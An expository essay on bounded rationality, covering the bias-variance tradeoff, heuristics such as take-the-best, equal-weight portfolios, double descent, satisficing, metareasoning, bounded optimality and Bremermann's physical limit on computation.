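A robot that keeps recording the wallpaper can also mistake a coincidence for a pattern. Suppose it has made five trips, each past a different wallpaper. In its records the wallpaper predicts the door perfectly, but only because no wallpaper appears twice. If the door was closed on the one trip with stripes and the robot now expects a closed door wherever it sees them, it may predict worse than a robot that ignores the wallpaper. More memory or a faster processor wouldn't help, because the mistake comes from having made only five trips.

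Scarce data alone can therefore be a reason to use a simpler model, which may be why the one-data-point rule beat Google Flu Trends. Psychologists have used this argument to defend heuristics in general, but its strength depends on how the agent learns from its data.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose an agent learns to predict something from a limited sample of data. With a different sample it would have ended up with a different model. The *bias* of its method is the difference between the truth and the average of all the models it might have learned. The *variance* measures how widely those models scatter around their average, and *noise* is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. As Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) explain in *Homo Heuristicus*, the average squared error is

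bias² + variance + noise.

For example, suppose a driver's journey time depends on 20 quantities, such as the delay that rain causes, and also varies unpredictably with a variance of 1. She can estimate all 20 by least squares, which means choosing the values that make the squared errors on her past journeys as small as possible. Or she can estimate the two most important and ignore the rest. The full model has no bias, while the small one has a squared bias of 0.2. If she fits k quantities to n journeys, the variance is k/n times the noise variance. Leaving out the noise itself, which is the same for both models, her errors are:

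| Past journeys | 2 quantities | 20 quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.005 + 0.2 = 0.205 | 0.05 |

The small model wins with 40 journeys and loses badly with 400. Computing power doesn't come into it, since a laptop can fit either model instantly. (The k/n rule applies to new journeys in the same conditions as the old ones. In new conditions the errors are larger, especially for a model with nearly as many quantities as there are journeys.)

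Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 days. Curves of higher degree, which have more quantities to estimate, always came closer to the days in the sample, but a curve of degree 4 best predicted the other days. In an invented climate where the true curve had degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve could match the true curve exactly.

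### Judging by one clue

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, even if gathering and processing that information takes no time or effort. They call this a *less-is-more effect*. People often defend heuristics on different grounds, as a way to save time and effort by giving up some accuracy.

The main example is a rule called *take-the-best*. Suppose someone has to guess which of two German cities is larger from a list of yes-or-no clues. She starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether the city is the capital. If the answer is yes for only one city, she picks that city and stops. Otherwise she moves on to the next clue, such as whether the city has a major-league football team. A clue's reliability is the share of pairs in which it picks the larger city, counting only pairs where the answer is yes for one city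 and no for the other. She calculates this separately for each clue, without checking whether two clues give much the same information.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 real data sets, with tasks such as guessing which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They compared it with multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every clue, and *tallying*, which picks the option with more clues in its favour. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half.

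| Method | Average number of clues used | Correct on data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the best at fitting the data used to build it and the worst at predicting new data. When Gigerenzer's group asked experts to guess the outcome, they had typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

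*Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, Collins's review of the book that described this contest, points out some ways the contest favoured the simple rule. Only two of the datasets had more than 100 examples, and many had between 10 and 30. Regression also received only yes-or-no versions of clues that were originally numbers. When it could use the numbers, it tied with take-the-best at 76%. Bayesian networks, which take account of how clues depend on one another, later beat take-the-best by three points. The contest shows that a rule that uses very little information can keep up with standard methods on small datasets, but not that it is the best method available.

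Other researchers then compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods on the city task. Take-the-best did at least as well as the others when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, and worse when they learned from more. But the test included the cities the methods had learned from, which favors methods that memorize. When Henry Brighton repeated the comparison and tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size.

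Brighton also tried a more careful version of the rule, which accounts for the overlap between clues when ordering them. Its accuracy fell to about the level of the complex methods. The original rule seems to do well because it reduces variance by not estimating how clues depend on each other, which would take more data than is available.

This advantage depends on the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the two versions in two artificial worlds. When every clue was as closely related to the right answer as possible, the simple version did better. When the clues were unrelated to each other and each mattered more than all later clues combined, the careful version did better, even though the simple version had no bias there. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore call heuristics *ecologically rational*, meaning that whether a heuristic is good depends on the environment. For example,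 earlier research found that tallying does well when the clues overlap, all of them together predict the outcome only moderately well, and there are no more than ten examples per clue.

### Dividing money equally

The best-known less-is-more result outside psychology concerns investment. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the best balance of average return and risk. His formula requires estimates of the average and variance of each asset's return, and of its covariance with every other asset's return. For 25 assets that means 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances, 350 estimates in all. The simplest alternative is to put the same amount into each asset, which requires no estimates.

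DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, used seven sets of monthly returns to compare dividing money equally among investments with 14 more elaborate methods. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal division on return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor, or amount of trading.

They illustrate the problem with two assets that both return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. Since the assets are equally good, an investor should put half her money in each. But if she estimates the first asset's average return at 9%, under Markowitz's formula she would put 635% of her money into it and finance this by selling short an amount of the other equal to 535% of her money. Errors of this size are common, since with ten years of data the estimated difference between two such assets' average returns is typically off by about 0.9 percentage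 points.

Based on the behaviour of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that Markowitz's formula would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Investors usually work with 60 or 120 months. Gigerenzer has turned the 50-asset result into a story in which investors have to wait about five hundred years, but Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind it is messier. The calculation covers only the formula with no correction for estimation errors. In simulations, DeMiguel and colleagues expected optimization to win if there were few assets, a long record, and a best portfolio that was much better than the equal one. They used equal division only as a standard for judging other methods and did not recommend it.

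Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. Again no method beat equal division on every dataset and measure, but more methods than before beat it on some of them. Markowitz's formula did much worse than equal division on a set of US industries, with a return per unit of risk of 0.06 compared with 0.22. It did much better on a set of portfolios grouped mainly by company size and book value, at 0.42 compared with 0.19. An investor who didn't know in advance which kind of market she was in would have had good reason to divide her money equally.

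### Heuristics as extreme beliefs

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that heuristics often beat regression but deny that ignoring information is what makes them good. They start from *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights w that minimize

(squared error on past data) + θ Σ wᵢ².

The second term penalizes large weights. If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. In Bayesian terms, a larger θ means a stronger belief, before seeing the data, that the weights are close to zero.

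Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the agent already knows whether each clue counts for or against an option. As the prior belief gets stronger, the weights all shrink towards zero and the ratios between them approach one. A choice between two options depends only on those ratios, so in the limit the agent just counts clues, which is the tallying heuristic. If the penalty instead applies only to the connections between clues, the limit is the take-the-best heuristic. Each heuristic is therefore what a Bayesian would use if she were so sure of her beliefs that no data could change them.

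If heuristics and regression are opposite ends of a scale, there are methods in between. The driver in the regression example could fit all 20 quantities and then multiply the 18 less important ones by a factor c. If those 18 are unrelated to the first two, her error is

0.2(1 − c)² + (2 + 18c²)/n.

Setting c to 0 gives the small model, and setting it to 1 gives the full one. With 40 journeys, the best c is about 0.31 and its error is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the small model and 0.5 for the full one. With 400 journeys, the best c is about 0.82 and its error is 0.042, again lower than either model's.

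Parpart and colleagues found the same pattern in the 20 datasets from the take-the-best contest, with an intermediate strength of belief doing best in every one. They trained their models on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons, with 1,000 random splits for each. The heuristics' advantage over ordinary regression also depended on the amount of data. On a house-price task, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100. Regression beat tallying when both methods were given the direction of each clue in advance. Part of regression's earlier weakness had come from getting some of those directions wrong.

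This is a strong reply to the claim that less information is better in itself. An agent with the right prior beliefs and unlimited computing power would never gain by throwing data away, but an agent has to get those beliefs from somewhere. Parpart and colleagues compared the strengths by their accuracy on the test data, whereas an agent has to choose one before it sees the outcome. It can hold back some of its data to try out different strengths, though that is hard when it has little data. The investment results suggest that this difficulty is real. Equal division is the right choice for someone certain that all assets are alike. Several of the methods that DeMiguel and colleagues tested were Bayesian compromises between estimates and prior beliefs, and they didn't consistently beat equal division either.

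Parpart and colleagues also leave open whether a brain could carry out the intermediate methods. If these methods take too much computation, people may use heuristics to approximate them with less, which brings back the old idea that heuristics give up accuracy to save effort.

### More parameters than data points

Modern neural networks seem to contradict this argument. Many have more parameters (numbers adjusted during training) than training examples and can fit their training data perfectly, yet they still predict new cases well. As parameters are added, error on new data first falls, then rises as expected, and then falls again, a pattern Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named *double descent*.

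This also happens in ordinary regression. Suppose there are 40 data points and the inputs are independent and follow bell curves. If more than one set of values fits the data perfectly, the agent takes the one whose squares have the smallest sum. The variance, in units of the noise variance, is then:

| Fitted quantities | Variance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 |
| 35 | 8.75 |
| 38 | 38 |
| 42 | 40 |
| 60 | 2.1 |
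| 400 | 0.11 |

With about 40 quantities, the agent has almost no choice in how to fit the data, and the fit may require enormous values that cancel out. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) gives a polynomial example in which the curve goes through every point but swings wildly between them. With 400 quantities, a great many solutions fit the data, and the smallest has low variance. But it also has a large bias, because the agent's estimates are on average only a tenth of the true values. Adding quantities improves the agent's predictions only if they help to describe the truth or if the smallest solution happens to be close to it.

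Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the general recipe is a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty of

Σ γʲ wⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x but 1,024 on x¹⁰. The model can represent very complicated curves, but if the data lie on a straight line, it will choose the line. Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of degree 15 with an unpenalized one and with one of degree 2, on three problems with varying amounts of data. The penalized polynomial was at least as good as both others every time. It needed no hard limit on its size, even when data were scarce.

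One way to make "simple" precise here is by the length of the shortest description of the trained model. Wilson uses a theorem under which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where errors are proportions of wrong answers, n is the number of independent examples, and K is the length of the description in bits, in a code fixed in advance. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the extra error is at most about 8 percentage points for a model that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and 26 for one that takes 10,000. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. A network with millions of parameters is not sparse, because training has to set them all, but it can still be short if its parameters compress well.

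Researchers disagree about how much of double descent this accounts for. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the second descent appears when researchers measure complexity by counting parameters, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Some researchers go further and call double descent an artefact of the wrong measure. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) objects that those researchers used measures that depend on the error itself and so could never have found a second descent. In an experiment on handwritten digits, networks with more parameters were less complex than smaller ones by a new measure, and the double descent disappeared. Counting parameters is therefore a poor guide to complexity, but a better measure doesn't explain every case, because a second descent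 remained with random forests, which combine many decision trees.

The source of the bias toward simple functions is also unclear. Networks with random parameters already tend to compute simple functions before training, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether this tendency survives training.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of how the preference for simple models should change with the amount of data. It treats learning as minimizing the combined length of the descriptions of the model and the data. Suppose a driver can predict whether the drawbridge will be up from the time of day, which is right 80% of the time, or from a tide-based rule that takes 500 bits more to describe and is right 95% of the time. Recording what happened takes about 0.72 bits a day with the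 first rule and 0.29 with the second. The tide-based rule therefore gives a shorter total description only after about 1,150 days, and until then a learner of this kind should keep using the time of day.

More data can thus make a learner give up a misleading shortcut. Marty and colleagues also predict that more data can make it adopt a complicated cue that later proves unreliable, which it would have avoided with less data. Their theory and Wilson's recipe both suggest that an agent with little data has a reason to prefer simple functions, but not necessarily a small model.

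### Six hundred features and twelve months

In 2024 Bryan Kelly and colleagues applied this idea to the stock market, where data are scarce and noisy. According to *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), forecasts of returns rarely explain more than 5% of the variation. Kelly and colleagues turned economic indicators into many random features and found that a market-timing strategy earned more on average as they added features. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) follows their procedure with 600 features and only 12 months of data for each forecast, or 50 features per month. Beyond about that ratio, adding more features stopped helping in practice.

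Their model was a ridge regression, so its forecast is always a weighted sum of the returns in those 12 months, however many features it has. The economic indicators change slowly, so their values are similar across all 12 months and closest to the present in the most recent ones. The forecast should therefore resemble an average of recent returns. Stefan Nagel showed in 2025 that the model is closely related to a simple rule that gives the latest month 12 times the weight of the oldest and adjusts for how much the indicators have varied. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) tested this and similar rules and found that the rules' success on new data seems to come largely from what the historical average already captures.

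## How a bounded agent should decide what to simplify

Researchers can try several simple rules on the same data to see which works best, but an agent has to decide how far to simplify before it knows how much this will worsen its decisions. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several standards for deciding this well. Some apply to the option the agent accepts, some to the reasoning that led to it, and some to the program that did the reasoning.

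### Taking the first good offer

Simon set out his model of satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The model sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the agent's *aspiration level* as the boundary. In his example, a man selling a house counts any offer of $15,000 or more as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He takes the first acceptable offer, so he doesn't have to work out whether a better one might come later.

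An agent raises its standard for a satisfactory option when it easily finds options that meet it, and lowers the standard when it doesn't, so an agent that aims too high at first will eventually accept something. The agent can also respond to failure by looking for options it hadn't considered. Simon thought that more persistent agents rely more on this search and less on lowering their standards.

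A seller who knew the odds of every future offer could calculate the best minimum price for each day. Simon showed that the seller should accept an offer if it is higher than the price he could expect, on average, by waiting and choosing well afterwards. Suppose the seller has four days, gets one offer a day, and every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely. On the last day he has to take whatever comes, which averages $15,000, so on the third day he should refuse anything lower. He can then expect an average of $16,250 from the last two days, so that becomes his minimum for the second day. By the same reasoning, his minimum for the first day is about $16,950.

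This calculation requires almost complete information about future offers. Simon expected a seller without this information to start with a high asking price, watch what people offer, and adjust. Russell and Subramanian (*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995) objected that such models describe how people and firms behave but give no general guidance on how to design an agent.

### When another thought is worth its cost

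Another approach is to put a price on thinking. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about one's own reasoning, for example to decide whether to continue it. The statistician I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess program's search this way in 1968, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory around 1990. They defined the value of a computation as

(expected improvement in the decision) − (cost of the computation).

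The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and acts as soon as none has a positive value.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, give an example with three plans. A bold plan is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a steady plan is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the value of a familiar plan is known. Finding out the true value of either uncertain plan costs 0.2. If the agent makes the best choices after its first step, its average result is:

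| First step | Familiar plan worth 0 | Familiar plan worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Examine the bold plan | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Examine the steady plan | 1.01 | 1.20 |

When the familiar plan is worthless, the agent should examine the bold plan. Half the time it will find that the bold plan is worth 1.5, and otherwise it can still take the steady plan, which is worth 1 on average. The average result is 1.25, or 1.05 after subtracting 0.2 for examining the bold plan. When the familiar plan is worth 1, the agent should examine the steady plan first, because it can take the familiar plan if the steady one turns out to be worse. The value of thinking about one plan depends on the others, so an agent can't rely on a fixed ranking of what to think about.

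A common shortcut is to evaluate each computation as if it were the last. This makes agents stop too early. Suppose a driver's usual route gets her to work on time on 70% of days. A new route's chance of doing so could be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely, and she can simulate trips on it. One successful simulation would raise her estimate for the new route from 50% to 67%, which is still too low to change her mind. Under the shortcut, the simulation isn't worth running, so she stops. But the first two simulations have a one in three chance of both succeeding, which would raise her estimate to 75%. Suppose the effort of each simulation is as bad for her as a drop of 0.1 percentage points in her chance of being on time. Running one simulation, and a second if the first succeeds, would improve that chance by about 1.7 points on average, for effort equivalent to 0.15 points. A bound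 that Hay and colleagues proved implies that the best policy here never runs more than 207 simulations.

Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the usual route is on time half the time, and the new one is on time either a third or two thirds of the time. After one simulated success and one simulated failure, the driver has the same beliefs she started with, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it still is. The best policy can therefore lead her to think about a decision for longer than the decision is worth, although the average amount of thinking stays finite.

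The shortcut can be useful even though it is wrong in general, as Russell and Wefald showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. They used it to build a program for the board game Othello that soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same theory to language models.

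### Judging the program instead of the decision

Russell and Subramanian pointed out that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. They proposed judging the agent's program as a whole. If M is the machine, L is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of environments the agent might face, then a *bounded-optimal* program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L,

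where V is the average value of what happens when M runs l. Any time the program spends thinking, or thinking about thinking, lowers V if it makes the agent act too late. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose perfect moves, but it would lose on time.

The best program for a slow machine may not be a cut-off version of the best program for a fast one. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that sorts letters and has three procedures for reading addresses, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose the machine has 6 seconds per letter. If it starts the 7-second procedure and stops when time runs out, it has no answer and scores 0. If it runs the procedures in order from worst to best, it finishes only the first and scores 0.2. The best program runs only the 5-second procedure and scores 0.5. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second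 procedure takes 3.5 seconds, so the best program uses that one.

The answer also depends on what the agent knows about its deadline. If the next letter may arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, the slow machine scores 0.25 with the middle procedure and only 0.21 with the best one. A designer who doesn't know the pattern of deadlines can write a program that tries one procedure after another, doubling the time limit each time. Russell and Subramanian proved that this program, run on a machine four times as fast, does at least as well as the best program for any particular pattern of deadlines, provided it gets a signal when time is up.

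A given machine always has a bounded-optimal program, but that program can be hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67,108,864 programs, and Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which of them plays the best chess. They also left open whether such a program would contain a detailed model, a coarse one or, as in Brooks's robots, no explicit model at all.

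### Explaining human shortcuts

Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a decision as the one that maximizes

E[value of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used],

over all the heuristics a human brain can carry out. This can determine which parts of a situation to leave out. In work by the economist Xavier Gabaix that Lieder and Griffiths describe, a decision-maker attends to a variable according to how much it varies, how much it affects her choice and how costly attention is. She assumes default values for everything else. Another analysis, by Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman, found that it is often best to reason with only the one to three most relevant variables.

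In one experiment, people chose between bets whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The payoffs were hidden until people clicked on them one by one. A computer search for the best strategy found a rule nobody had described before. When the stakes are low and one colour is very likely, the best strategy is to look only at what each bet pays for that colour and take the first bet that pays enough. This rule combines satisficing with take-the-best, and a follow-up experiment confirmed that people use it for the kind of problem where it is best.

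Other experiments measured how well people plan. They achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, but matched the best strategy on only about 55% of steps. Quite different strategies can evidently do almost equally well, so a high score doesn't show that someone is using the best one. The method can also show that people think too much. In tasks such as judging which way most of a set of dots is moving, people gather more evidence than is worth the time it takes.

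The main weakness of this approach is that researchers have to assume how much effort thinking takes. If the predictions fail, Lieder and Griffiths recommend revising the assumptions about the task or how the mind works and trying again. With enough freedom to do this, researchers could make almost any behaviour look optimal. In Ortega and Braun's model, β is larger when thinking takes less effort. If β is 2, the driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel should be right 88% of the time. If she is right only 73% of the time, setting β to 1 makes that optimal too. Any accuracy between 50% and 100% is optimal for some value of β.

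Researchers can avoid this by fixing β in one situation and using it to predict behaviour in another. If β is 1, doubling the benefit of the quicker route should raise the driver's accuracy from 73% to 88%. If it doesn't, the model is wrong about her unless the researchers change β again.

Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes move from using optimality as a research method to claiming that people are close to optimal. In their response, Lieder and Griffiths describe the approach as a methodological advance. Researchers who use it as a method can reasonably revise their assumptions, but then a good fit is not evidence that people use their resources well.

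### Deciding how long to decide

Suppose an agent could perform 100 different computations but has time for only five. There are about nine billion ways to choose five in order, so finding the best sequence could take much longer than performing all 100. The agent should therefore limit the time it spends choosing. But setting that limit also takes time, as does deciding how long to spend setting it. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls this the regress problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) observes that with a good reasoner, perfect metareasoning (finding the best computations to perform) is likely to do worse than none, because the agent would have found the same solution with less computation. Some metareasoning can still be better than either perfect metareasoning or none.

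Lieder and Griffiths reply that people hardly ever have to solve this problem themselves. Evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly found good heuristics already, which people simply use when they face a decision. A designer can do the same for a machine. The machine then follows its program without first deciding whether to, so the regress stops. If 1,000 hours of design work cut a tenth of a second from the sorting of each of a billion letters, they save nearly 28,000 hours.

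This explains how an agent can act sensibly without an endless series of decisions, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of choosing the program. Designers also have limited time, so they must stop looking for improvements at some point. Evolution doesn't deliberate, but it can only select among the variants that arise.

A policy settled in advance can also fail when circumstances change. Suppose the house seller has learned his acceptance levels in the market described above and then moves to a city where offers range from $20,000 to $30,000. Every offer now exceeds his levels, so he accepts the first one, which averages $25,000. With the right levels he could have expected about $27,400. Simon's rule would raise his level after an easy sale, but by then he has sold the house. To do better, he would need to recognize that his old rule no longer applied and have some way to decide how much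 effort to spend checking.

Lieder and Griffiths accept a version of this point. A separate heuristic for every situation would take far too many resources, and people's experience of the world is limited. They therefore define a weaker standard, which requires only that a heuristic be the best one given the information that experience and evolution have provided. They also expect people to need heuristics for choosing heuristics. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may meet the weaker standard and still do badly.

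### Do limits change what is rational?

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that simplifies well is fully rational or just has a good excuse for falling short. Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that a rational agent has to make some, but not all, of the inferences that follow from its beliefs. Savage's example of the bet on a digit of π supports this view, since the person who guesses the digit instead of computing it doesn't seem to need an excuse.

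The traditional view is that she has still fallen short of an ideal that is the same for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to arithmetic, where teachers use different methods with children and adults but the correct answers are the same for both. A child who estimates 17 × 24 as 400 may have used her time well, but the answer is still 408. On this view, limits affect the advice we should give people, but not the standard for judging the result. Some statisticians have therefore tried to measure how far a person's probabilities depart from perfect consistency.

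Critics also complain that a standard tied to people's limits depends too much on context. It would be odd, for example, if a driver's careless choice of route became rational because she was tired after a long day at work. Lieder and Griffiths treat a person's limits as fixed within an analysis, but allow that exhaustion may change them enough to require a new analysis. They don't give a general rule for which limits should count. Thorstad's *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* defends bounded rationality against this complaint and against the charge that its standards are mere conventions. It also discusses what role is left for ideals.

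He proposes resolving the paradoxes by separating the question of whether an agent thought well from whether it then acted well. It may be rational to spend only a minute on a decision even if that leads to an irrational choice. Other philosophers avoid this odd result by relaxing the standard for the choice, or by counting any choice as rational if it came from rational deliberation. Separating the questions seems better because we can then say that the house seller was right not to spend weeks studying the new market but wrong to accept the first offer.

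An engineer can choose only among programs her machine can run, so an unattainable ideal doesn't determine which one she should install. But she can use the ideal to see how much she could gain from a faster machine. In the letter sorter example, the slow machine can score at most 0.5 with 6 seconds per letter, and 0.7 is possible with more computing power, so a faster machine could raise the score by 0.2.

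## Why faster computers do not exhaust very large search spaces

If the letter sorter ran twice as fast, it could use its best procedure. An agent that compares sequences of actions gains much less from a faster machine, because the number of sequences multiplies with every step it looks ahead. A driver with three exits at each junction has 3 possible routes after one junction, 9 after two and about 3.5 billion after twenty. Computer scientists call the average number of continuations at each step the *branching factor*.

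### The heuristic search hypothesis

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976, Newell and Simon describe a problem as a test that recognizes solutions and a generator that produces candidates. In chess, checkmate is easy to test for, but nobody has a generator that goes straight to a winning strategy. Under their *heuristic search hypothesis*, people, computers and other systems that work with symbols solve problems by generating candidates and modifying them step by step until one passes the test. The search has to be heuristic because these systems can carry out only a limited number of steps in the time they have.

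Newell and Simon acknowledged that one can imagine a machine without this limit. It would explore every branch of a search tree in parallel, so each level would take no longer than the last even as the number of branches grew. They set this machine aside, remarking that this excluded no real person or computer.

An agent with limited resources has to choose which candidates to examine, and it can choose well only if the candidates have some pattern that it can detect and use. Suppose a burglar faces a lock with six dials of ten digits each, and every combination is equally likely. If the lock gives no clue until it opens, she needs about 500,000 attempts on average, whatever order she tries the combinations in. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, she needs at most 60. With twelve dials, the lock without clicks takes about a million times as many attempts on average, while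 the clicking lock takes at most 120.

Newell and Simon give the example of solving the equation AX + B = CX + D. One could try numbers for X until the equation holds, or subtract CX from both sides, subtract B, and divide by A − C. Each step of the second method brings the equation closer to the form "X = …", and the method has a branching factor of one. They make a similar point about linear programming, a standard method for planning production or transport, which may take a lot of calculation but never has to go back and try another branch.

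These examples suggest that "heuristic" is too strong a word. The person who solves the equation neither lists the candidates nor uses a rule that might fail. An agent with scarce resources can't list every candidate in a very large space, but whether it has to accept a method without guarantees depends on how much pattern it can use.

Newell and Simon based the hypothesis on twenty years of experience with programs and on studies of people, not on a proof. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. Research suggested that chess masters could recognize about 50,000 patterns of pieces, which they used to pick out moves worth considering. Newell and Simon warned against relying on even the biggest and fastest computers to make up for missing knowledge of this kind. They accepted that no theory ruled out playing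 good chess by brute force, but thought experience had made it look much less promising.

### How much deeper a faster machine can look

If the branching factor is b, there are b^D sequences of D steps. A machine that can examine N sequences in the available time therefore looks D = log N / log b steps ahead. A machine s times as fast examines sN sequences and reaches a depth of

log(sN) / log b = D + log s / log b.

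The gain is the same however far ahead the machine could already look:

| Branching factor | Extra steps from a machine 1,000 times as fast | Extra steps from a machine 1,000,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (roughly that of chess) | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 (yes-or-no variables) | 10.0 | 19.9 |

A step in chess is a half-move, a move by one player. Teaching notes from the University of Texas at Austin give the same figures of two and four half-moves, and advise students to use knowledge of the problem to reduce the search. If computers double in speed every two years, a chess program that considers every move can search one half-move deeper about every ten years. Even that small gain in depth may noticeably improve its play.

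Knowledge helps more because it lowers b. A program that examines 1.8 billion sequences can look six half-moves ahead if it considers all 35 moves each time. If it could safely consider only six, the same work would take it almost twelve half-moves ahead. Without this knowledge, it would need a machine more than a billion times as fast to look that far. (Alpha–beta pruning, which skips moves that provably can't affect the result, achieves about this reduction at its best.)

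A faster computer helps much less when each added variable doubles the work. If a calculation on n variables takes 2ⁿ operations, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle about 40 variables in the time the slower one needs for 30. If the calculation takes n³ operations, the faster machine can handle 300.

### Bremermann's limit

This leaves open whether a fast enough computer could search all of a very large space. In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann tried to work out how fast any computer could be, whatever its design.

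A machine has to represent information physically, for example by how much energy each of its parts holds. Suppose it has eight units of energy, where one unit is the smallest difference it can measure. A single part that can hold 0 to 8 units has nine possible states, so it represents about 3.2 bits. Two parts that can each hold 0 to 4 units represent about 4.6 bits together. The best arrangement is eight parts that can each hold 0 or 1 unit, which together represent 8 bits. The most bits a machine can represent is therefore its total energy divided by the smallest energy difference it can measure.

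By Einstein's formula, a machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy, where c is the speed of light. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a measurement lasting t seconds can't distinguish energies closer together than h/t, where h is Planck's constant. In one second, the machine can therefore process at most

mc² / h

bits. For one gram this is about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷, which Bremermann rounded up to 2 × 10⁴⁷. He counted the bits that pass through all the machine's internal connections, so the limit applies to parallel computers as well as serial ones. He offered it as a conjecture because the argument didn't cover every complication.

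The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, and ten billion years last about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ seconds. A computer as heavy as the Earth that ran for that long could process

(2 × 10⁴⁷) × (6 × 10²⁷) × (3.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 4 × 10⁹²

bits. Bremermann compared his limit with an estimate that chess has 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves. This figure comes from assuming about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, one by each player, and 40 pairs per game. Even at one bit per sequence, the Earth-sized computer would get through less than one in 10²⁷ of them. A picture made of 100 by 100 squares, each black or white, is far worse, with 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ or about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible patterns.

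Bremermann concluded that speed alone would not solve the difficulties of pattern recognition and theorem proving, and that researchers would have to look for better methods. His numbers show that no computer can list all these possibilities, but some problems with a huge number of possibilities can be solved without listing them. For example, a hundred numbered cards can be in about 10¹⁵⁸ different orders, far more than the Earth-sized computer could list, yet a person can sort them in a few minutes.

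### Later estimates of the limit

The physicist Seth Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that critics faulted Bremermann for misinterpreting the uncertainty principle, which doesn't determine how long it takes to measure an energy. The principle does limit how quickly a system can change into a clearly distinguishable state. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its minimum needs at least h/4E seconds for such a change.

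Lloyd treats each elementary logical operation as one change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. For one kilogram, with all its mass counted as energy, the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The new limit is four times mc²/h. On a problem with yes-or-no variables, a machine four times as fast can search only two more variables in the same time, so the correction makes almost no difference to very large searches.

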